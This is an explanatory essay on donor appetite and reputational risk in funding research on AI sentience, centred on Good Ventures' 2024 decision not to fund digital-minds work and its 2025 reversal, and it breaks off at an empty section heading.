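# Reputational risk and donor appetite in funding research on AI sentience

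## What is being funded, and how donors sort causes

AI sentience is the capacity of an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Researchers disagree about whether any system has or could have this capacity. A small field of philosophers, neuroscientists, computer scientists and lawyers studies that question, as well as what people should do if such systems exist or if much of the public comes to believe they do. The field depends on a few philanthropic donors, some of whom have hesitated for reasons other than the value of the work. They worry about seeming to treat chatbots as people and about being associated with other controversial causes, and any one large donor will stand behind only a limited number of causes.

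AI welfare means how well or badly things go for an AI system, if it has interests at all, and also the work of studying and protecting those interests. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Sentience and moral patienthood often go together, but a being could have one without the other. In a 2018 update on how it divides its money, the grantmaking adviser Open Philanthropy allowed for the view that moral patienthood depends on something other than consciousness, such as a special obligation that humans have to one another. Someone with that view could accept that a machine suffers and still deny that its suffering matters much morally. Funders mostly use the term "digital minds" for AI systems that might be conscious, sentient or moral patients, and for research on them. The term doesn't specify which of those properties matters.

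### What a research grant assumes

Three claims are easy to confuse but need very different evidence: that present chatbots are sentient, that some future AI system may be, and that research to find out is worth funding.

Nobody can establish that present chatbots are sentient. Longview Philanthropy advises donors, and its *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for work on digital minds, acknowledges that there is no established framework or reliable method for telling whether an AI system is sentient, or what its experiences would be like if it were. The call lists introspection and self-reports (what a model outputs when someone asks about its inner states) among the topics that need study.

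The claim that some future system may be sentient is much weaker, since it concerns only a possibility. The 2025 announcement *Digital sentience funding opportunities* reported that scientific experts increasingly regard near-term AI sentience as a real possibility. The people describing expert opinion here were launching a grant programme on the subject, so their description should count for less than a survey would.

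Whether research on AI sentience is worth funding depends on how likely sentience is, how much would be at stake, whether the research could change what anyone does, and what else the money could buy. A person who thinks sentient AI improbable can still think the research worth funding, much as a householder who doubts there is a gas leak may still pay for an inspection. A negative answer would also be useful. Longview Philanthropy warns that increasingly person-like systems could lead people to attribute moral status to them falsely, harming humans economically and psychologically, and that overzealous sympathy for AI models could block steps to reduce the risks they pose. Even a donor who is certain that no chatbot feels anything has some reason to fund work on those mistakes.

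Donors who fund research need to accept only this claim about the worth of inquiry. Longview's stated preference for open-minded work over advocacy fits that position. Some of the work it funds depends more on the possibility of sentience. For example, it funds the study of welfare measures such as letting a model end a conversation, which would do nothing for a system with no interests. A donor can also accept that AI might become sentient and still reasonably decline to fund the research, because if no reliable test exists, it may produce papers without an answer. Longview replies that empirical work might sidestep otherwise intractable philosophical questions, and that the existing research comparing AI systems with theories of consciousness is at least ten times smaller than it should be. Whether empirical work can do this is unknown, and a donor's view of the field depends a good deal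 on their guess.

### From donor to grantee

Usually a donor provides the money for this research, a foundation holds and disburses it, an adviser finds and assesses projects, and a grantee does the work. The most important example of this arrangement is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Good Ventures has said it has no full-time staff and relies on Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell for research and recommendations. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017.

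Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the essay announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion, and that it had stayed separate from Good Ventures, its founding client, so that it could one day advise other donors too. It directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. With the new name, it turned its program areas into funds that several donors can pay into.

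Two 2021 grants for research on AI sentience came to just under $450,000. According to Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,552 for a project investigating AI consciousness and moral patienthood. The money was to support postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* describes a companion grant of $237,931 to Mila, the Montreal machine-learning institute collaborating on the project.

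Donors make the final decision on what their advisers recommend. Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that its staff would summarise their reasoning and disagreements, and that the funders of Good Ventures would then decide how to divide their capital. Those funders, Tuna and Moskovitz, also sat on Open Philanthropy's board of managers at the time, so the two organisations were less separate than these roles suggest. Because the donor decides, an adviser may think well of work that the donor will not fund, which is the background to Good Ventures' refusal in 2024 and its change of position in 2025.

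### Focus areas and sub-causes

Advisers first choose broad problems to work on, rather than comparing every proposal with every other. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others) and tractability (whether more money would produce progress). Staff begin with a quick investigation based on interviews and background reading. If a cause looks promising, they write a full literature review, sketch a strategy and sometimes make exploratory grants. If the cause still meets the criteria, the adviser launches a fund and hires someone to lead it, though it delays entering some areas when it cannot find the right person.

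The resulting categories are nested. Good Ventures has "focus areas", such as farm animal welfare, and "sub-causes" within them; insect welfare would be a sub-cause of animal welfare. A focus area can also belong to a broader category. Open Philanthropy's page for a 2019 grant, *Rethink Priorities — Farm Animal Welfare Research*, places farm animal welfare under Global Health & Wellbeing.

These labels determine who reads a proposal, which budget could fund it, and which other proposals it competes with. As of 2018, for example, Open Philanthropy set a fairly stable budget for each focus area and left most decisions about individual grants to the specialist in charge.

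A university's proposal to study whether language models have anything like pain would require three separate decisions. *Classifying* the proposal means deciding what category of problem it belongs to, and so which team, budget and standard of comparison apply. *Prioritizing* it means judging how much good another $200,000 would do there compared with, say, a campaign against cages for hens. *Assigning* it means deciding whether Good Ventures, another of the adviser's clients, or someone else should pay. These decisions influence each other in practice, but asking whether a cause may be classified on reputational grounds makes sense only if they are kept apart.

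### Worldview diversification

Prioritizing is hardest when the ranking depends on values. Open Philanthropy's approach to this problem goes back to *Worldview Diversification* (2016), an essay by Karnofsky, one of its co-founders. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Uncertainty between worldviews mixes doubts about facts, morality and method.

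His main example compared malaria prevention with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated that about $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the loss of one year of human life. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. If a hen's year is worth as much as a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human's year is worth 100 times as much, they still do about 100 times as much good. If chickens do not suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good at all, so better cost data will not settle the comparison.

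Worldview diversification is the policy of putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible. Good Ventures adopted it too, and published its own shorter version of the essay. One argument for it relies only on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in many causes ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good in the best worldview or 1 unit in any other. Putting everything behind the best yields 5 × 2 = 10 units, while spreading the money evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. On the same assumptions, spreading the money loses its advantage once the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, since 9 × 2 and 9 + 9 are both 18. Karnofsky accepted that this argument fails if the opportunities under one worldview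 are orders of magnitude better.

He also had an argument that does not require a common unit. If people with irreconcilable values bargained before any of them knew who would be rich, they might well agree that whoever ended up with far more money than the others should spend some of it on what each of the others cared about most.

The 2018 update proposed putting the policy into practice by dividing Open Philanthropy's capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. Open Philanthropy expected at least half to go to improving the long-term future, and around 10% to "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that can be justified without exotic reasoning. The alternative was to compare all grants by expected value. If there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, its expected weight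 is 0.5%, so a grant helping 300,000 chickens beats one helping 1,000 humans. But the result depends on the unit. If value is measured in human lives, a chicken is worth either at least 1% of a human or nothing, and even a modest probability on the first view sends most of the money to animals. If value is measured in chicken lives, a human is worth either under 100 chickens or some astronomical number, and the same modest probability on the second view sends all of it to people. Open Philanthropy saw no clear principle for choosing between the units.

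In its late-2025 explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving put the philosophical argument for diversifying first. It calls moral incommensurability, the lack of a shared scale for weighing worldviews, its most compelling reason, but admits that this position is controversial. It names four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and an Animal-Inclusive view.

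All of these texts discuss public perception, some more prominently than others. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that a varied portfolio would make the organisation useful to donors who shared its general values but disagreed with its best guesses. He also observed that some people questioned the organisation's motives because some of its causes were so unconventional. He thought that working on a broad range of causes, including some that were easier to justify, would help casual observers such as journalists understand its values correctly, and that over time this could make a substantial difference to "our brand and credibility". He presented the point about the press as one of several additional practical benefits, and his case for a varied portfolio rested mainly on uncertainty and diminishing returns.

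According to the 2018 text, Open Philanthropy also wanted to influence the way many philanthropists choose causes, and thought its odds of doing so would "fall greatly" if it went all-in on animals. Karnofsky had a personal reason for wanting the straightforward-charity bucket as well: he saw it as a costly and credible signal of good values. Without it, he thought, a version of himself less immersed in AI risk would instinctively distrust him. The other board members, including Tuna and Moskovitz, generally did not share that reasoning, but they still wanted the bucket and would probably have agreed that they would worry more about self-deception without it. How the giving looked was therefore a reason for Karnofsky to create the bucket, but what went into it depended on how plain the reasoning for it was.

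Little of this remains in the 2025 explainer. Coefficient says only that working across causes helps others understand that a consistent concern for helping people guides its work. It no longer lists among its reasons that a broad portfolio is useful to other donors. Other donors are now part of the explainer's intended audience.

None of Coefficient's four worldviews mentions AI systems as possible beneficiaries, and funders could place research on AI sentience under animal welfare, under AI risk, or in a programme of its own. Like work on animal welfare, it asks which non-human beings can suffer and how much their suffering should count. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* records $315,500 in 2021 for general work on those questions, filed under farm animal welfare and intended partly to inform worldview diversification itself. The research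 also concerns the same systems and companies as work on AI risk. The Montreal grants sat in that focus area, and Longview looks for applicants who understand how digital minds bear on AI-related catastrophe. The Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview set up in 2025 with two other funders, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, is a dedicated programme. A proposal filed under animal welfare competes with campaigns for hens, one filed under AI risk competes with efforts to prevent catastrophe, and one in a dedicated programme competes with other proposals about digital minds.

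## Good Ventures' refusal in 2024 and its change of position in 2025

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some areas and, for the time being, would not enter new ones. The announcement doesn't mention digital minds, but Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, did when he shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, gave research on the moral patienthood of digital minds as an example of a field that his staff had wanted to explore and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. His post drew 143 comments, and most of what is publicly known about the reasons comes from Moskovitz's comments there.

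### The announcement

Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it had already told the grantees immediately affected. It ruled out new causes only "by default" and only in the near term, so it could still make exceptions.

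Good Ventures said it refused because it was overstretched. It had spent a couple of years adding focus areas quickly, on its way to a "spend-down" rate of giving, one high enough to use up a foundation's money over time. Each new cause and sub-cause took its leaders significant time and energy, which its plans had not allowed for. It now wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders had time for and felt more "bought in" on.

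Good Ventures also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. This is a little hard to reconcile with the remark about being bought in, since people who aren't bought in on a strategy usually doubt its value. But a donor can accept an adviser's estimate that a grant is worth making and still not be convinced enough to defend it publicly. Moskovitz's later comments come close to that position.

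Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. Berger confirmed this in the comments, adding that Good Ventures had not been deferring to Open Philanthropy on how to weigh the pros and cons. The distinction mattered less to applicants than it might have because, as Moskovitz acknowledged, Open Philanthropy's staff had few other donors to take a proposal to. One critic called the change huge and predicted that if Berger surveyed his staff, they would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" and said that "huge" was a judgment call.

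### An area never entered

Berger had called digital minds a *potential* focus area, so Good Ventures was declining to start a programme rather than closing one. It had supported individual projects, including through the Montreal grants of 2021, but had never had a budget or team for the subject. When a commenter asked about cuts to animal welfare, Berger said that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing and that some of the areas Good Ventures was "exiting (or not entering)" were related to AI.

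A programme that never started adds nothing to annual grantmaking, so the 5% figure does not measure what the field of digital minds lost. A grantee can also learn little about its own position from the figure, because a small part of a very large donor's budget can be most of a small field's income.

Neither organisation published a full list of the areas affected. A commenter listed the ones they knew of: wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds, and gene editing. The commenter thought the list was nearly complete for animals, was less sure about other fields, and did not know whether gene editing included work on human diseases such as malaria. Because the list groups digital minds with fields from which Good Ventures was withdrawing support, it is easy to mistake the refusal for a cut. Another reader pointed out that digital minds was the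 only affected area for which Berger had publicly invited other funders to come forward. A donor who cared about invertebrates would have had to learn about the gap from the comments. Moskovitz said he was deliberately giving few specifics because each one gave critics something more to attack.

### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, and the site now shows his comments as anonymous. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), an Aceso Under Glass podcast episode about the affair, cautions that other people's comments in the thread are anonymous too. Several of the most important comments appear under his name in older copies of his user page. Others can be attributed to him by their content, because he refers back to those comments or speaks as the person who controls Good Ventures' grants.

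The argument about motive began when a commenter asked why digital minds should take up more of Good Ventures' bandwidth than technical research on AI safety. The commenter said "limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism for not being bought in. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, then offered two guesses. The first was that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work valuable and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. The second was that they had strong views about anything that might hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might create more problems for them.

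Moskovitz replied that he generally believed all of the work was valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second guess "basically right", but added that he thought the downsides affected the effective altruism movement and its brand as well as the two of them. As an example, he said that work on digital minds encourages people to think AI safety concerns are about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

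He later retracted his agreement, saying that readers had universally misunderstood what he meant to affirm. In a separate comment he explained that Habryka's second guess had two halves joined by "or", and that he had been responding to the half about weirdness and costs, which he was glad to see because he read it as going beyond reputation. When Habryka's later comments seemed to him to be about public relations alone, he decided he had been wrong to agree. Habryka answered that he had not meant only public relations, or had meant the term very broadly. They may therefore have disagreed less about that sentence than either supposed.

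Moskovitz retracted only his agreement with a reading he thought too narrow, and he did not claim that reputation had played no part. He did say that his example was not about reputation. That is hard to accept, because if outsiders come to think that AI safety is about conscious robots, they will probably take it less seriously, which is a reputational cost to AI safety work even if nobody thinks worse of Moskovitz. He also did not retract his reply to a commenter who observed that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned areas Good Ventures was still funding. In that reply, he agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue and said that he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

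He also denied that he was arguing against research on digital minds. He said he saw digital minds as within the circle of moral concern, and had raised the costs to the movement only to show that his reasons weren't all personal or selfish. He did not think those costs made the work bad on balance. Since the field needed little money at that stage, he hoped another funder would support it and also take on the intellectual work and public communication. He felt that Good Ventures was more than fully occupied with AI safety.

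Moskovitz explained the decision in terms of energy, conviction and responsibility. One commenter had suggested that he simply did not want to keep funding things he did not endorse, and would rather do a few things well. Moskovitz said this was part of it. He said he spent some of his limited energy on nearly every cause, and that this was "a harder expenditure" when he lacked conviction.

He gave two examples, neither about digital minds. Good Ventures' national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and accepted the stress. Insect welfare cost little, but after long thought he was still not convinced that it was a better use of funds than work for chickens, cows or pigs. He would rather someone who felt strongly about insects took it over. He had deferred to his advisers on a growing number of small areas like this until, as he put it, it became too much.

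Responsibility came up most often in connection with the rationalist community, which is centred on LessWrong and tries to reason carefully about contentious subjects and to judge claims separately from the standing of whoever makes them. Moskovitz said he could not know all of Good Ventures' grantees and could not separate himself from responsibility for what they did, "reputationally or otherwise". He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He first tried to remove individual problem grants, but this failed because his impressions at the time of a grant did not predict the outcomes well enough, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. He therefore chose to cut in "broad strokes", knowing that he would lose some good grants with the bad. In March 2025, replying to Gooen in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, he described the effective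 altruism community as varied and often "specifically alien to me and my values".

Moskovitz was also concerned about the concentration of funding. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had provided a second large fortune for many of the same causes until it collapsed in 2022. He wrote that while FTX was active it had felt as though a plurality of donors was forming, and that he became fixated on the problem again once it was gone. He thought that having Good Ventures as the sole funder discouraged others from giving and created further problems.

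### Habryka's reading

Habryka thought the policy was closer to a blacklist than to a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, a cause Good Ventures still supported, but Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund it. Habryka concluded from this, an email he had received and what he had heard informally that Good Ventures was ruling out particular methods, associations and conclusions, even among people who shared its aims. He told Moskovitz that the people he knew who worked on digital minds did so because of their views on how AI would develop, and that their findings would be relevant to technical decisions in AI safety. He also said he would be very surprised if research on digital minds turned out to be bad for public relations.

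After Moskovitz described the policy in outline, Habryka thanked him for the clarification and said that Berger's post could have made it clearer how much the policy resembled a blacklist. By then the two men mostly agreed on what Good Ventures had done, but they still disagreed about whether it was wise and how large a part reputation had played.

Habryka made a stronger claim in the podcast of April 2025. According to Aceso Under Glass's summary, he holds that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. On his account, a grant's reputational risk had to be *obviously* low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, an adviser can end up more cautious than the donor, because staff who can't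 ask about doubtful cases will drop them, including some that the donor would have approved.

This explanation is useful because it links reputation to the shortage of time that Good Ventures itself described. But most of the evidence for it is Habryka's own testimony, and he had lost funding in the change. The hosts call the episode pretty one-sided and say that nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about that. They invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response.

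Readers of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* argued about whether the summary was fair to Moskovitz. One noted that Moskovitz had repeatedly called this description of his motives an oversimplification. Another replied that he had expressed frustration with specific misinterpretations while confirming the broad strokes. The first commenter, who was trying to present Moskovitz's side, then granted that reputation had some influence, clarifying that Moskovitz had objected to the framing but had not denied this.

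### How much of it was reputation

It seems clear that reputation was one of the reasons for the 2024 decision as a whole, and that Moskovitz linked digital minds in particular with harm to AI safety's reputation. His own comments are better evidence for this than anything in the podcast.

The claim that bandwidth was merely a cover for concerns about reputation is much weaker, and the two overlap more than the argument in the thread suggested. A controversial grant takes up a donor's time because someone has to answer the critics. It takes more if the donor isn't fully convinced by the case for the grant, because he must either study it or defend a position he only half holds. This also answers the commenter who asked why digital minds should take more bandwidth than technical AI safety. Moskovitz believed in technical safety research and already expected to defend it. A programme on digital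 minds would have given him a second subject to defend, which he thought would make the first harder to explain.

The distinction between lacking energy and fearing bad publicity still matters in practice. A donor who minds only how a grant looks would be content to give quietly or through someone else. Moskovitz wrote that an endowment run by others would not have protected him from blame, and he asked for other donors who would share the work of deciding, persuading and defending. He complained that calling the problem "PR" limited people's thinking about how to reduce it. His request is somewhat better explained by a lack of energy than by a simple fear of bad publicity, though someone afraid of bad publicity might also want other donors involved.

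It is unknown how much each reason influenced the decision about digital minds. Moskovitz gave different reasons for different areas. He was unconvinced about insects, and he distrusted some of the people the rationalist grants supported. Evidence about why Lightcone lost its funding therefore does little to explain why Good Ventures did not start a programme on digital minds. It would be most useful to know whether Good Ventures would have started one if nobody outside had cared either way. Moskovitz's statement that he was fully occupied with AI safety suggests that it might not have, but he also thought the work was valuable and cheap.

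Moskovitz's public account also warrants some caution because he was answering critics, some of them hostile, had chosen to leave out details, and had an incentive to make his motives sound less self-interested than they were. Some of what he volunteered was unflattering, though, such as his admission that he would rather lose potential value than remain responsible for a community he had come to distrust. He gave only his own reasons, and Tuna, who shared in the decision, may have weighed things differently.

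### Effects on grantees

Later in 2024, a forum post, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, invited affected groups to describe what had happened. The clearest losses were in animal welfare. The Shrimp Welfare Project had been getting 80–90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, under a grant due to end in late 2025. Some scientists working on insect sentience had also depended on Open Philanthropy, and the Arthropoda Foundation, formed to coordinate support for them, had not yet replaced all of the money. Other funders, chiefly The Navigation Fund, had promised to cover several gaps through 2026.

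For research on AI sentience, the main evidence is one cautious sentence from a representative of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose subjects include animal welfare and digital minds. The representative wrote that when Good Ventures stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, Rethink Priorities lost support for much of its recent work. The representative also believed, "in my albeit speculative estimation", that the organisation had lost significant funding for digital sentience because of the change. Rethink Priorities had raised some money to make up for this but had no long-term commitments.

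The hedge is appropriate. The Shrimp Welfare Project could point to a grant with an end date, but Rethink Priorities was estimating what it would have received from a programme that never opened. That estimate depends on guesses about how much Open Philanthropy would have recommended, how much of that Good Ventures would have approved, and how much would have gone to other applicants. Rethink Priorities gave no figure. The sentence is reasonable evidence that people in the field had expected the money, but not of how large the loss was.

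A refusal can also change what people propose. Moskovitz told Habryka that, judging by Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy staff felt, his decisions had evidently had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. Berger had already told readers to expect a higher bar for any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited bandwidth. Advisers and researchers who know this have some reason not to develop or write borderline proposals, and there is no record of proposals lost this way.

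### The October 2025 update

On 1 October 2025 Berger commented under his original post that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work that Open Philanthropy recommended on digital minds and AI moral patienthood. He wrote that it was also open to a wider range of recommendations on right-of-center AI policy and in a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term strategy. He said Good Ventures would consider these other areas case by case for now, but he did not attach that condition to digital minds.

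He gave no reason for the change, and several are plausible. More funders were active in the field after Longview and its partners launched their consortium in May. The subject had also become more respectable. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* pointed out that 22 of the 123 pages of Anthropic's model card for Claude 4 dealt with the model's potential moral patienthood. Or Open Philanthropy's staff may have persuaded Moskovitz and Tuna. If reputation had been the main obstacle in 2024, greater respectability would have lowered it. If the obstacle was a lack of energy, other funders could have taken on some of the work. If it was a lack of conviction, persuasion would have been enough. The reversal fits all three explanations of the refusal, so it does little to help choose between them.

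Berger did not consider the news a huge update. Open Philanthropy was working more and more with other donors, so he expected to be able to direct money to the most promising opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures. If he was right about the other donors, a refusal from Good Ventures would have mattered less by late 2025 than it had the year before.

The update announced a willingness to consider recommendations but came with no budget or grants. In January 2026 a newsletter for the field, *Digital minds in 2025*, reported only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work. Berger had also said that Open Philanthropy was still working out where digital minds should "slot in" and whether to hold a public call for applications.

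## What counts as a reputational cost

Much of the argument in 2024 was about "PR", a word people used for at least five different reasons to turn down a grant. A grant can harm the donor's own standing. It can cause spillover, an effect on the success of work it does not fund. It takes up bandwidth, meaning the time, attention and energy a donor has for understanding, overseeing and defending grants. The donor may also lack conviction that the work is worth funding, or may not want to be responsible for its results. Strictly speaking, only harm to standing and harmful spillover are reputational risks, because they arise when a grant makes other people think less of the donor or of work linked to the donor. The other reasons could apply even if nobody ever heard of the grant.

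| Reason for refusing | Who bears the cost | Would another donor bear it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to standing | The donor | Less, if few people have heard of them | The donor agrees to give anonymously |
| Spillover | The donor's other grantees and the people they help | Only if they fund related work, or if outsiders lump the donors together | Partners, recruits or officials leave the other work after bad publicity |
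| Limited bandwidth | The donor, their staff, and applicants who wait for an answer | Not if they have time to spare | The donor agrees once somebody else takes on the oversight and the public defence |
| Lack of conviction | The donor, who would be paying for work they doubt | Not if they believe in the work | Better evidence or arguments change the donor's mind |
| Unwillingness to be responsible | The donor, as a matter of conscience | Only if they share the donor's scruples | The donor refuses even a secret, effortless grant that they think would do good |

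In the 2024 comment thread, Moskovitz described how a grant had hurt his and Tuna's reputations. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Even so, he said, people in the city knew and "largely reviled" him and Tuna as Boudin's supporters, and publicly stating the facts helped only a little. He named no grantee or partner lost as a result. A donor who gives for the sake of others may accept that kind of harm.

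Spillover is harder to accept because it falls on people who had no say in the grant. If research on digital minds leads the public to confuse AI safety with a *Terminator* film, as Moskovitz feared, it harms the people working on AI safety and anyone their work would have protected. A reader of the Aceso Under Glass post asked whether Moskovitz cared about reputation only for what it provides, such as political influence and not having to deal with attacks. On that view, harm to standing matters mainly when it leads to spillover or uses up bandwidth.

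On bandwidth, Moskovitz said capital had come to feel almost infinite, and Good Ventures had assumed its other resources were too. One commenter wondered why Good Ventures could hand so much of its grantmaking to Open Philanthropy but not the strain that came with it. The commenter guessed that critics would blame the donors regardless of who picked the grant. Another guess was that Open Philanthropy looked for the best individual grants without taking enough responsibility for how its money changed a field, leaving that to Good Ventures. If those guesses are right, hiring more grantmakers would have done little for the donors' bandwidth.

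Lack of conviction, meaning doubt that a grant would do enough good, and unwillingness to be responsible for the grant are separate private reasons. A funder may accept that a grant would do good and still not want to have paid for it. In the comments on the Good Ventures update, one participant suggested that Moskovitz was in this respect a virtue ethicist, someone who judges conduct more by the character it expresses than by its total results.

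Reputation is also a convenient reason for donors to cite when their real objection is moral, because "this will put people off" leads to a shorter argument than "this is wrong". Their stated reason is therefore weak evidence of their real one. It would be more informative to remove one of the costs and see whether they change their answer.

### Weighing a grant against the donor's other work

Spillover can be put into a simple test. Let *v* be the good that a grant would do directly and *V* the good that the donor's other work does. Let *p* be the chance that the grant attracts hostile attention, and *f* the share of *V* that is then lost. The expected loss is *p* × *f* × *V*, so spillover outweighs the grant when

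*p* × *f* × *V* > *v*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grant would do 2 units of good and the donor's other work does 500. Spillover outweighs the grant if *p* × *f* exceeds 2/500, or 0.4%, so anything above a 4% chance of losing a tenth of the other work is enough. If the donor's other work does 10 units of good, *p* × *f* must exceed 2/10, or 20%. Even if hostile attention were certain, it would have to destroy more than a fifth of that work. A large donor may therefore reasonably refuse a grant that a small donor should accept, even if they agree about the value of the research and the likelihood of an attack.

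This depends on the field being small. Moskovitz understood that digital minds did not need much money in 2024, so *v* had a ceiling however rich the donor was. If the large donor could make a grant fifty times as big and get fifty times the value, *v* would be 100 and the threshold would be 20% again.

The argument that large donors should be more cautious assumes that hostile attention destroys a similar *share* of each donor's work. If a grant is worth 2 units and a bad newspaper story destroys 5 units of any donor's work, large and small donors should both refuse the grant only if the chance of the story is above 40%, and the large donor has no special reason for caution. A famous donor probably attracts more hostile stories, but a donor with many separate programmes may lose a smaller share of its work to each story.

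Donors can easily put the wrong figures into the test. *V* should include only work that the attack could damage. If 100 of the 500 units come from AI safety, and ridicule about conscious chatbots would not affect the malaria grants, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 2%. *p* should be the *extra* chance of hostile attention, since a prominent donor gets some anyway. A commenter on the Good Ventures thread who searched for critical coverage found only minor offhand remarks about digital sentience. This is weak evidence that *p* is low, because Good Ventures had no programme on the subject for journalists to criticise.

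The direct value needs a similar correction, because a donor who declines one grant can make another. If the next-best grant would do 1.8 units of good, the donor gives up only 0.2 by refusing, and the threshold for the large donor falls to 0.04%. With an alternative that good, almost any worry about spillover is enough to justify refusing.

The test doesn't account for how giving in to critics affects later attacks. Habryka suggested to Moskovitz, without holding the view strongly, that showing vulnerability to reputational threats would make Moskovitz's life more unpleasant overall. If critics learn that attacks change funding decisions, they have more reason to attack, and *p* rises for later grants. A donor who yields whenever the test recommends it could therefore end up worse off than one with a settled policy of ignoring attacks.

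### What researchers have measured

A brief search turned up no study of what happens to foundations after they make controversial grants. Researchers have looked more at how reputation passes from funders to grantees, and from one charity to another.

Willems, Waldner and Vogel (2019), in *Reputation spillover effects from grant-providing institutions*, tested whether a funder's reputation carries over to its grantees. They asked citizens how willing they would be to donate to a nonprofit, using a real-life example, and varied what they said about its funding. In some versions the funder was a foundation and in others a government department. Learning that the nonprofit had received a grant made no difference by itself. Awareness of the foundation affected people's willingness to give, but the researchers found no such effect for the government department.

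Willems and colleagues treat this as an effect of the foundation's reputation. Their own university's summary, *New Publication on Funding Reputation and its Effects on NPO reputations* (University of Hamburg, 2019), attributes it to familiarity with the funder, and people can be familiar with a foundation without admiring it. The experiment also measured intentions rather than donations. It gives some reason to think a foundation's name matters to the public, but it can't show whether a controversial grantee damages that name.

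Research on charities' shared reputations bears more directly on spillover. Grant and Potoski (2015), in *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Nonprofits*, studied charities rated by Charity Navigator, which also displays the ratings of their peers. An earlier conference version, *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities* (Potoski and Grant, 2013), describes a panel analysis that follows thousands of tax-filing American nonprofits over time. Grant and Potoski found that collective reputation affects a charity's success in raising funds.

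This makes it more plausible that *f* can be above zero. But a charity rating is a judgment of quality, and ridicule of an odd research topic may work differently. Charities also depend on donations from the public, while a foundation with its own fortune is more likely to lose partners, staff or influence, which tax returns don't record.

A little evidence suggests that *f* can be small. *MacArthur, the San Francisco DA, and the Pitfalls of Funding Government Programs* (2024), an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports a researcher's finding that none of the school districts the Gates Foundation worked with rejected its money, though that work was harshly criticised. But organisations that need a grant are likely to be among the last to reject a donor. An official who can get advice on AI policy elsewhere, or a scientist with several job offers, gives up much less by avoiding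 a donor who has become an embarrassment.

Some grantees do return grants. The Christian Post's *Baylor cites sexual ethics code in returning $643K LGBTQ+ grant* reports that, after a backlash, Baylor University, a historically Baptist institution in Texas, returned a $643,401 grant for a study of LGBTQ+ inclusion in churches. The trustees of the Eula Mae and John Baugh Foundation, which had made the grant, publicly criticised the university for returning it. The backlash destroyed *v*, the value of the grant itself, but the article reports no harm to the foundation's other work. A donor considering a controversial project at a university should allow for this risk too. If there is a one-in-four chance that the university will back out before any work is done, a grant that would otherwise be worth 2 units has an expected value of only 1.5.

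Better data may be coming. UMass Amherst's *Wu, Paik Win NSF Grant to Study Philanthropy's Response to Social Movements* announces nearly $300,000 from the US National Science Foundation for a "first-of-its-kind" database of how foundations in five metropolitan areas respond to social movements through their grants. It might show whether foundations retreat from contested causes, but not what they would have lost by continuing to fund them.

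Even good data might not settle a large donor's decision. An expected loss of 0.4% of everything a foundation achieves is far too small to detect amid ordinary year-to-year changes. Researchers might be able to estimate *f* from past attacks, but *p* would still be mostly guesswork for research on AI sentience, which has received few grants.

### Whether unusual work attracts support

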